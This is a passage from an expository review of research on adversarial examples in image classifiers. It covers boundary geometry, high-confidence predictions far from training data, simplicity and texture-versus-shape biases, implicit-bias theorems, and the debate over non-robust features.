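Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of random noise carrying a picture across a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, provided there is some gap between the picture and the boundary. If typical pictures lay almost on the boundary, both noise and an ordinary test would quickly reveal the problem. Noise is a poor test and a poor remedy because its average effect on any weighted sum is zero, so it often leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. When Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on heavy noise, the networks lost a lot of accuracy and remained about as easy to attack.

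If the boundaries were perfectly flat, as the simple calculation assumes, even noise ten times the size of the attack would almost never cross them. In the reported figures it crosses them more often, so the boundaries probably bend towards the pictures in places, unless the gradient search missed much smaller attacks.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection. ReLU networks, whose units output either their sum or zero, are piecewise linear, so the scores change at constant rates within one region of pixel space and at different rates in the next. Goodfellow's explanation assumes that the network behaves like a single weighted sum near a photograph, which would put the photograph and its altered copy in the same region. The paper found them in different regions, and a line in the direction of the attack crossed more regions than a line in a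 random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

It does rule out a network that is exactly linear around each photograph. It is less damaging to the idea that many small effects add up, because a network's output can keep rising even if its slope changes often. The one-step attack measures the slope only once, so it would hardly work if that slope were not a fair guide over the distance the attack covers. The changes in slope also offer some hope. If training finds the right weights, a deep network can stay constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels, which, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a purely linear model cannot do.

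### Confidence far from the training images

The attacks so far move a picture a short way across a boundary. There is a separate problem a long way from any boundary. In the last layer, class k wins wherever its score is higher than that of every other class j:

(w_k − w_j) · z + b_k − b_j > 0

Each of these conditions selects the points on one side of a flat boundary. If there are at least as many features as classes, then, barring special coincidences among the weights, the score of class k rises faster than all the others in some direction. A point in the region stays in it however far it moves in that direction. The region for "panda" therefore includes the neighbourhood of the training pandas and also an unbounded area beyond them with no training examples of any class.

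Confidence rises along the way. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 66.5%. Multiplying them by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, raises it to 99.995%, although the order of the classes is the same and there is no new evidence for any of them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks this also happens in pixel space. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are only finitely many patterns. Start at the all-zero picture and multiply some other picture x by a larger and larger number α. Eventually the pattern stops changing, and from then on the scores follow

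f(αx) = α · Vx + a

where V and a no longer change. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α, so the confidence in one class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting picture x, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V, which would be a strange outcome of training. A rule that rejects pictures with low confidence is no help, because the confidence is high.

In contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks assign nearly equal confidence to every class when an input is far from all of the stored examples. With ten classes, each gets about 10%.

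Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem about ReLU networks concerns points outside the range of valid images. Pixel values stop at 1, so multiplying a photograph by a thousand doesn't produce a valid image. The theorem makes networks' high confidence on fooling images less surprising, but it doesn't prove that any particular fooling image must exist.

For pictures inside the box of valid pixel values, Hein and colleagues proposed a change to training. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises the network's confidence in the class it rates most likely for each one. Penalising confidence only on the noise images still left it high on images close by. They therefore searched within 0.3 of each noise image for the point where confidence was highest, and penalised confidence there. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated pictures, and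 test error stayed about the same.

### Errors between two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented task with no photographs. This rules out the possibilities that engineered inputs exist only because real photographs are complicated or because the altered copies are not really photographs. Every input is a point in 500 dimensions. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. The correct rule is to measure the distance from the centre.

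They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping each search on the sphere where it began so that every point it found still belonged to the same class. The errors it found were on average only 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

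A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is a stretched sphere,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation and the α's are numbers that the network learns. It is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, yet well over half of its α's were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the numbers that are too high and too low average out and the sum comes out right. An attacker concentrates the length on a few coordinates whose α's are wrong.

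This network got every α right when it was trained on more data, 50 million fresh points in all. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and trained it on the smaller set, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, while the average loss continued to fall. Training was reducing the loss by making the network more confident on typical points at the expense of rare ones.

They also proved a limit that applies to every possible classifier for this task. If p is its accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

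Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

up to a constant factor. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves a share p of a bell curve below it. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10.

In the proof, a fixed amount of error is as far as possible from everything else when it forms a cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface ends at a latitude of about 78 degrees, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap reaches down to about 6 degrees. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so almost every point is near the cap. The distance to the cap grows slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

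Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, one with 29 million weights. For every network, the distance from inputs to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for any classifier with the same error rate. On this task, therefore, reducing the error rate was the only way to increase that distance much.

This conclusion assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, but pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. To test how much this matters, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of handwritten digits but lies 6.59 away from the digits on average. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. So the geometry of the digits would allow a far more robust classifier than the one training produced, at roughly the same accuracy. Adversarial training supports this, since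 it has moved errors further away without reducing their number. High dimensions make nearby errors easy to have, but what networks learn must be part of the reason they have so many on real pictures.

### Pictures that nobody can tell apart

All these results measure distance with a formula. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) starts instead from what a person can distinguish. Two pictures are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if that person cannot then come to know that they are different. Kamberov calls such pictures doppelgängers. One example is a pair of photographs of a cat that most people cannot tell apart but that the network MobileNetV2 labels "tabby" and "Persian".

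A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different, so indiscriminability is not transitive. For example, according to Weber's law, people notice a difference between two weights only when the ratio between them is large enough. If the threshold is 2%, 100 grams feels the same as 101.5, and 101.5 feels the same as 103, but 100 and 103 feel different.

Suppose a classifier sorts weights into "light" and "heavy". A chain of weights, each indistinguishable from the next, leads from the lightest to the heaviest. The label has to change somewhere along the chain, so the classifier must give different labels to two weights that no one can tell apart. Training cannot prevent this. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined only if some classifier could use all of its labels without separating such a pair.

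By that standard, sorting all possible pictures is probably not well defined. Any photograph can be faded into any other in 255 steps, with no value changing by more than 1/255 at each step. The change to the panda was about that size, so under ordinary viewing conditions each frame looks the same as the next. Any classifier that labels the first frame "panda" and the last "container ship" must therefore give different labels to two neighboring frames that look the same. But the label could change near the middle, where the frames are double exposures that people would hesitate to name. The altered panda is only about one step away from a photograph that people name without hesitation. Kamberov's argument shows that some of these splits are unavoidable, but it does not explain why networks put them so close to clear cases.

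Kamberov also finds a link between robustness and accuracy. Suppose each picture's lookalikes make up at least some minimum share of all the pictures a classifier receives. Once the classifier's error rate falls below that share, every mislabelled picture has a correctly labelled lookalike, so removing all such pairs requires removing all the errors. This resembles what Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres, but it assumes a well-defined problem. It could hold for photographs of pandas and ships if no chain of lookalikes connects them, but the fade connects them once its in-between frames count as pictures to classify.

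## What a network prefers when the data do not decide

Many settings of the stretched-sphere network classify a million training points correctly, and some of them also classify every other point correctly. Training on the million points still produced a setting that makes errors elsewhere. Both kinds of setting fit the training labels, so something other than the labels determined which kind training found.

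A learner is a procedure that takes a set S of labelled training images and returns a rule for labelling images. V(S) is the set of all rules that label every image in S correctly. The learner's inductive bias is whatever determines which rule in V(S) it returns or, since training involves chance, how likely it is to return each one.

Every learner needs a preference among the rules that fit its data, as a small example shows. There are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white pictures of three pixels by three. Suppose each belongs to class A or class B, and a learner has seen the labels of 500. The other 12 pictures can be labeled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and each way gives a different rule that fits all 500 examples. For any unseen picture, 2,048 of these rules give A and 2,048 give B. Averaged over all 4,096 possibilities, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen pictures right. A learner can do better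 only if its preferences happen to match how the labels are actually assigned. Real training sets cover a far smaller share of the possible pictures. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images out of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of that size.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could separate the two classes in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels. People would normally use shape, but the network used position. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

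### Where the preferences come from

The star-and-moon network could easily learn the position rule because it had separate weights for each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which uses the same weights across the whole picture, could not have used position.

Gradient descent can reach many possible solutions, and the initial weights affect which one it reaches. Nguyen and colleagues' two networks, which differed only in these weights, classified many fooling images differently. The optimiser, which updates the weights, also affects the solution. According to Geirhos and colleagues, large steps favour simple patterns that many images share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and memorise single images.

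Developers can also build in a preference through data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images with their original labels. A mirrored panda labelled "panda" excludes every rule that gives the mirrored picture another label. The choice of labels also affects what the network learns. If zebras are the only striped things among the labels, the network can identify them by their stripes alone, whereas a caption such as "a zebra lying beside a fence" requires more information from the picture.

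### The simplest cue that works

A cue here is a property of the pictures that could help predict the class, whether or not a network uses it. For example, a classifier could separate white swans from bears by colour alone and be right except on polar bears. Shape would work better but is harder to compute. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, where they tested which kind of cue networks learn.

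One measure of a cue's simplicity is the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. If the cue is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs only one piece, a cut at zero. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four cuts.

Each artificial example had 50 numbers, and each number predicted the label perfectly by itself. One number needed a single cut to separate the classes, while the other 49 needed four cuts each. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the examples after training, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the other 49 instead did not change performance. The networks could still learn the harder cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

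Shah and colleagues made two classes of images, one with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car and the other with a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, even though the photographs alone were enough for GoogLeNet to reach 95.4%.

Preferring one simple cue makes a network easier to fool. If a rule combines d cues, an attacker has to change many of them, and the total size of the change grows with √d. If the rule uses only one cue, a change of fixed size is enough, no matter how many other cues agree with the correct label. When researchers computed a single change that would fool a network on many of the digit-and-photograph pictures, 99.3% of it fell on the digits. The preference can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another test, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple cue and 100% using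 the complex ones, but the trained networks scored about 95%.

The slope of the loss suggests why networks prefer simple cues. Once a simple cue has raised the confidence in the correct class to 99.9%, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is only −0.001, so learning a harder cue would reduce the loss very little.

Adversarially trained networks on these datasets combined several simple cues, which made them somewhat more robust, but they still ignored all the complex ones. It is uncertain how far this carries over to real photographs. Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but they point out that demonstrations like Shah's use partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. Ordinary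 photographs rarely contain one simple cue that predicts the class perfectly, so a network has more to gain from learning several.

### Why training can miss a robust network

A network may be easy to fool even when it uses every useful cue. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks that sort points into two classes by the sign of one output:

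N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The training set has m points in d dimensions, each at distance √d from the origin. The lines from the origin to any two points are nearly at right angles. The points are therefore far apart, and a robust network exists. It has one unit for each training point, with a threshold that keeps the unit at zero for all the other training points. To change the network's label for a training point, an attacker has to move the point by a distance proportional to √d.

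Gradient descent arrives somewhere else. Earlier work had shown that, once every training point has the correct label, further training in very small steps turns the weights towards a solution of this problem, or at least towards a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for one:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

Here θ is the list of all weights and thresholds, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class. Training thus favours small weights that still give every point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that for every network meeting those conditions, one fixed change to the input, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the label of every training point. If both classes are well represented, the size of this change is at most a constant times √(d/m).

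In their simplest example, each training point lies on its own axis. Suppose there are 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, so that any two points are about 141 apart. Compare two networks that give every training point a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

| Network | Weights of unit j | Threshold | Change needed to flip a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2xⱼ/d | 1 | At least 50 |
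| Smaller weights | xⱼ/d | 0 | 2.83 is enough |

Without thresholds, every training point sits exactly where the units for the other 9,999 points begin to switch on. An attacker moves the point slightly towards all 5,000 points of the other class at once. Each of the units for those points then outputs only 0.0004, but together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. Smaller weights with the same scores bring the boundary closer to the points in this network, whereas in a single-layer classifier they would move it further away.

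*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new points and to training sets with more points than dimensions. The data form k clusters, each with one label, and the cluster centres are nearly at right angles. A robust network with one unit per cluster again exists. Gradient training instead produces a network that labels new points almost perfectly, but a change of about √(d/k) to each point, where d is the number of dimensions, flips nearly all of those labels.

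The direction of each cluster's centre is good evidence for its class, so the clusters contain no misleading cues. The weakness comes from how the network combines these directions. Near any point, the robust network responds only to the direction of that point's own cluster, while the trained one responds to all k. A follow-up, *Feature Averaging* (2024), describes each hidden unit as learning a weighted average of the useful directions. The harmful change to the input depends only on the data, so the same change causes errors in every network that training might reach, much as perturbed images transfer between real networks.

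The assumptions exclude most real classifiers. The theorems cover only networks with two layers, two classes and no convolution, trained in infinitely small steps until the loss is close to zero. They also require the centres of the clusters to be nearly at right angles to each other, but unprocessed photographs are far from this because all their pixel values are positive. Even for pictures with 150,528 values, centres exactly at right angles, and a spread within each cluster of a tenth of a centre's typical coordinate, the condition allows at most eight clusters. The theorems therefore describe a trend as the numbers grow and give no figure for a particular photograph.

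Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments that did not meet their assumptions. They trained networks on up to about 31,600 random points in d = 1,000 dimensions. A single change much smaller than √d flipped the classification of all the points with the lowest scores, which made up at least 92% of each training set. Making the network 80 times wider barely affected the size of that change.

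### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known experiments on the preferences of real image classifiers compare texture with shape. The two usually agree in ordinary photographs, since an animal with the outline of a cat also has cat fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program to make pictures in which texture and shape disagree, combining the shapes in one picture with the surface pattern of another. One example is a cat covered in elephant skin.

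They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Four networks classified the same pictures. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Viewer | Shape bias |
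|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

To test whether the architecture caused the low shape bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, and the earlier low score came largely from the training photographs.

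Training on ImageNet also does little to make a network learn overall shape. The researchers tested a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary test photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures, even after training on them.

Later work supports the idea that training data can shift the preference. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) found that networks gave more shape-based answers when they had trained on line drawings before colour photographs.

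### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict test on several grounds. The borrowed textures include colour and pieces of outline. They also cover the background, so the texture class takes up more of the picture than the shape class. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

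People also conclude more from the test than it measures. A network might follow texture when the cues disagree but still classify well without texture when nothing contradicts the shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, which 20 people also classified by choosing written category names. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour.

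The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept. ViT is a standard vision transformer.

| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
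| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy when pieces of the images were shuffled, which removed local shape but kept texture. This loss is hard to explain if the network mainly counts patches of texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape.

However, the comparison between the columns isn't quite fair. By the researchers' measurements, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% must come from removing more of one cue than the other. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could themselves cause errors. The result rules out pure reliance on texture but does not reliably rank the cues.

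The rows are easier to compare because every viewer saw the same pictures. Better training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on disrupted local shape and brought it close to the transformer's, so the improvement did not require a transformer. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) likewise attributes the preference for texture or shape mainly to training data and augmentation. CLIP came closest to people overall, possibly because it learned from captions, but its training pictures also differed from those of the other networks.

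Other tests have since confirmed parts of the criticism. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the borrowed texture from the background of the conflict pictures. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs does, though the networks themselves were unchanged.

The 2026 results on language training still depend on the test used. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks mostly chose texture in conflict pictures and that language-guided ones moved towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) used the original conflict test and found no clear shape preference in OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP. It attributes this to a flaw in the test, on the grounds that learning from captions should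 favour shape, and proposes a replacement. That argument depends on captions actually favouring shape, which Burgert and colleagues' figures for CLIP support. *The Shape of Events* (2026) is more cautious about its own shape-biased model, claiming only a change in preference, not less reliance on texture.

### Shortcuts and tiny changes

Classifying the star-and-moon pictures by position is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on the training images and on test images from the same distribution, but fails when conditions change in a way that wouldn't affect the intended rule. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the intended task,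 so the token would be a good cue for a program meant to sort scans by hospital.

Relying on a shortcut and being sensitive to tiny changes are separate faults. A tester detects a shortcut by changing the suspect cue as much as necessary while leaving the object alone, whereas an attacker measures sensitivity by looking for the smallest change in any direction that flips the label.

A classifier can rely on irrelevant evidence and still resist small changes to a picture. Suppose it answers "cow" whenever a picture's average green value exceeds 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a picture of a meadow averages 0.7, an attacker would have to lower its green values by 0.2 on average to change the answer, which is more than ten times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows. By contrast, the networks trained on Frei and colleagues' clusters use only legitimate evidence, but a relatively small change fools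 them.

A network that relies on shape may still be easy to fool, because its score for "cat" still comes from many small contributions from many pixels. The conflict test doesn't measure how far a picture is from the nearest boundary. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on repainted pictures made ResNet-50 more accurate under most kinds of visible distortion, such as noise and changes in contrast. But *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) argues that the preference for shape may not have caused this gain, since the altered training pictures could have produced each separately.

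The evidence is better in the other direction. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes networks favour shape, even though the training does not explicitly target shape. However, their hidden units are not strongly biased towards either shape or texture, and mostly detect simple, low-level patterns.

Geirhos and colleagues think classifiers fail on perturbed images at least partly because of shortcut learning. On this view, the tiny changes alter faint patterns, now usually called non-robust features, that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

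## Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers fail on perturbed images because they use non-robust features. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for furriness, whether or not a network computes it. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all images.

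A feature is useful if it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, so that the feature times the label is above zero on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

As before, S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is below zero. It is evidence for the right class on ordinary images and for the wrong class on attacked ones.

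### Ten thousand weak cues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give an artificial example in which a learner benefits from using such features. Suppose each picture supplies 10,000 independent cues, each a number that averages 0.03 in the direction of the true class, with a standard deviation of 1. One cue is right about 51% of the time. The sum of all the cues averages 300, with a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100, because independent errors largely cancel. Zero is three standard deviations below the average, so the sum is right 99.87% of the time.

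If an attacker shifts every cue by 0.06 against the true class, each cue averages −0.03 and the sum averages −300. The sum is then right 0.13% of the time, although a single cue has barely changed and is still right about 49% of the time.

The cues are real evidence, and without them the learner could only guess. Their sum is reliable because their errors are independent, but the attacker pushes all the errors in the same direction. This changes each cue's usefulness, as defined above, from 0.03 to −0.03, and that of the sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, from 0.95 to −0.95.

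A single highly predictive cue can also be non-robust if it is faint. Suppose cue A averages 1 in the direction of the true class with a standard deviation of 0.5, and cue B averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Cue A is right 97.7% of the time, while B is almost never wrong. The most accurate rule weights each cue by its average divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives 4 for A and 500 for B. Shifting both cues in a typical picture by 0.058 toward the wrong class would flip its label under this rule, whereas a rule that used only A would withstand shifts of up to 1.

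Ilyas and colleagues analyse cases like this as a mismatch between two distances. The classifier measures a difference relative to how much the data vary in that direction, while the attacker's limit is in plain pixel values. They prove that adversarial training, in this setting, has the same effect as overestimating how much every cue varies, which reduces the weight on faint cues the most.

### Rebuilding the training images

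Photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust features from the rest. Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a network adversarially, so that it relied mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer of features gave nearly the same values for both.
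3. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it now matched.
4. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so in principle only the features that the robust network uses can predict the class. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They tested every network on the original test photographs. Attack sizes below are straight-line pixel distances, on a scale where all-black and all-white pictures are about 55 apart.

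| Training | Unaltered photographs | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Networks trained with the same method on two different sets of images had 4.49% and 48.20% accuracy under attack. The training images therefore affect how easy a network is to fool.

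Later tests make the improvement look smaller. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment while letting an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of the attacked images correctly, while the network trained on rebuilt images classified 2.0% correctly. They found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap. If so, the experiment did not fully separate the two kinds of feature, and it can't show how robust a network would be if it were trained on images with only robust features.

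### Learning from labels that look wrong

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless or misleading:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose another class and changed the image by a pixel distance of at most 0.5, so that the network would output that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the class they had chosen.
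4. They trained a new network, from random weights, on nothing but these images and labels.
5. They tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version, the researchers chose each new label at random. In the other, they used the next class on the list, so every altered cat was labeled "deer" and every altered dog "frog". They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

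| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the next-class version, every training image that shows a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from shape would label ordinary cats "deer". The network trained on these images chose the next class for 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and the correct class for 43.7%, while guessing would be correct for 10%. It therefore learned more from the small changes made to the training images than from the mislabeled shapes.

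Using an adversarially trained network to make the changes reversed the result. A network trained on those images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test photographs and the next label on the list for 65.5%. Small changes can hardly reverse the features that a robust network uses, so the new network learned to connect what the images visibly showed with the wrong label.

The random version is weaker evidence than the next-class version, because each change may also push robust features very slightly towards the new class. Those features have no other connection with a random label, so a network could learn from the slight push. Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) tested this by training a simple classifier on ten features that were provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, after training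 on the next-class version.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version on five small collections of medical images, with similar results. The new network reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest images for pneumonia, against 50%. Goh's objection applies to these figures too.

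### The argument in steps

The case that Ilyas and colleagues make has four premises:

1. Ordinary training gives weight to features that help predict the class, whether or not a person can see them.
2. Ordinary photographs contain useful features that a small change can reverse.
3. Trained networks rely on some of these features.
4. An attacker can reverse them while leaving the features that people use almost intact.

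If all four are true, a network can be easy to fool even if its training went perfectly. The failure doesn't require overfitting, too little data or a badly designed network.

Shah and colleagues found that networks often ignore useful cues when a simpler one is enough, so the first premise needs to be qualified. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept a similar limit in *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they point out that a feature's presence in the data doesn't mean that every network will learn it. The third premise therefore needs its own evidence. The evidence for both the second and third premises comes mainly from the mislabelled images.

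Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what those images show. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 very briefly, used it to relabel all 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. In another trial, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

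Wallace explains the learning as distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. The false labels came from a trained network, so they contain information about how that network classifies. Under this explanation, the learning does not depend on perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this kind of copying is what they had in mind. Suppose the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because the picture is green. The second network then learns to associate green with frogs, and it does well on ordinary photographs only if greenness helps identify frogs there. This answers the charge that the features are useless, since useless features would leave the second network at chance. But the pictures of clothes show that a training set can also pass on a skill unrelated to the content of its pictures. The mislabelled images are therefore evidence about the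 first network's features. They are evidence about photographs only because the first network learned from photographs and the second works on them.

### Perturbed images without useful features

A different objection is about how far the conclusion extends. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbed images that fool one network but contain almost nothing that another network can learn from. The usual search for a perturbation lowers the attacked network's loss for the wrong class. Nakkiran's search also lowered the loss for the correct class on ten other networks, trained separately on the same data. This steered the search away from any change that would be evidence for the wrong class in general.

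Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of image, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Result | Usual search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a freshly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on ordinary photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's rate of next-class answers | 40.4% | 75.9% |

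So a network can have flaws of its own that an attacker can exploit without manipulating any useful feature. In the column for the usual search, with these larger changes and a smaller network, the false visible connection influenced the new network more than the non-robust features did, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How far non-robust features outweigh visible ones in this experiment depends on how the images are made.

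Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no easily broken features. The task is to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

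Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that many perturbed images work through useful features, not all, and that repairing flaws in networks therefore won't be enough to stop the attacks. The evidence supports this claim but not the broader one in their original paper, which called the vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data".

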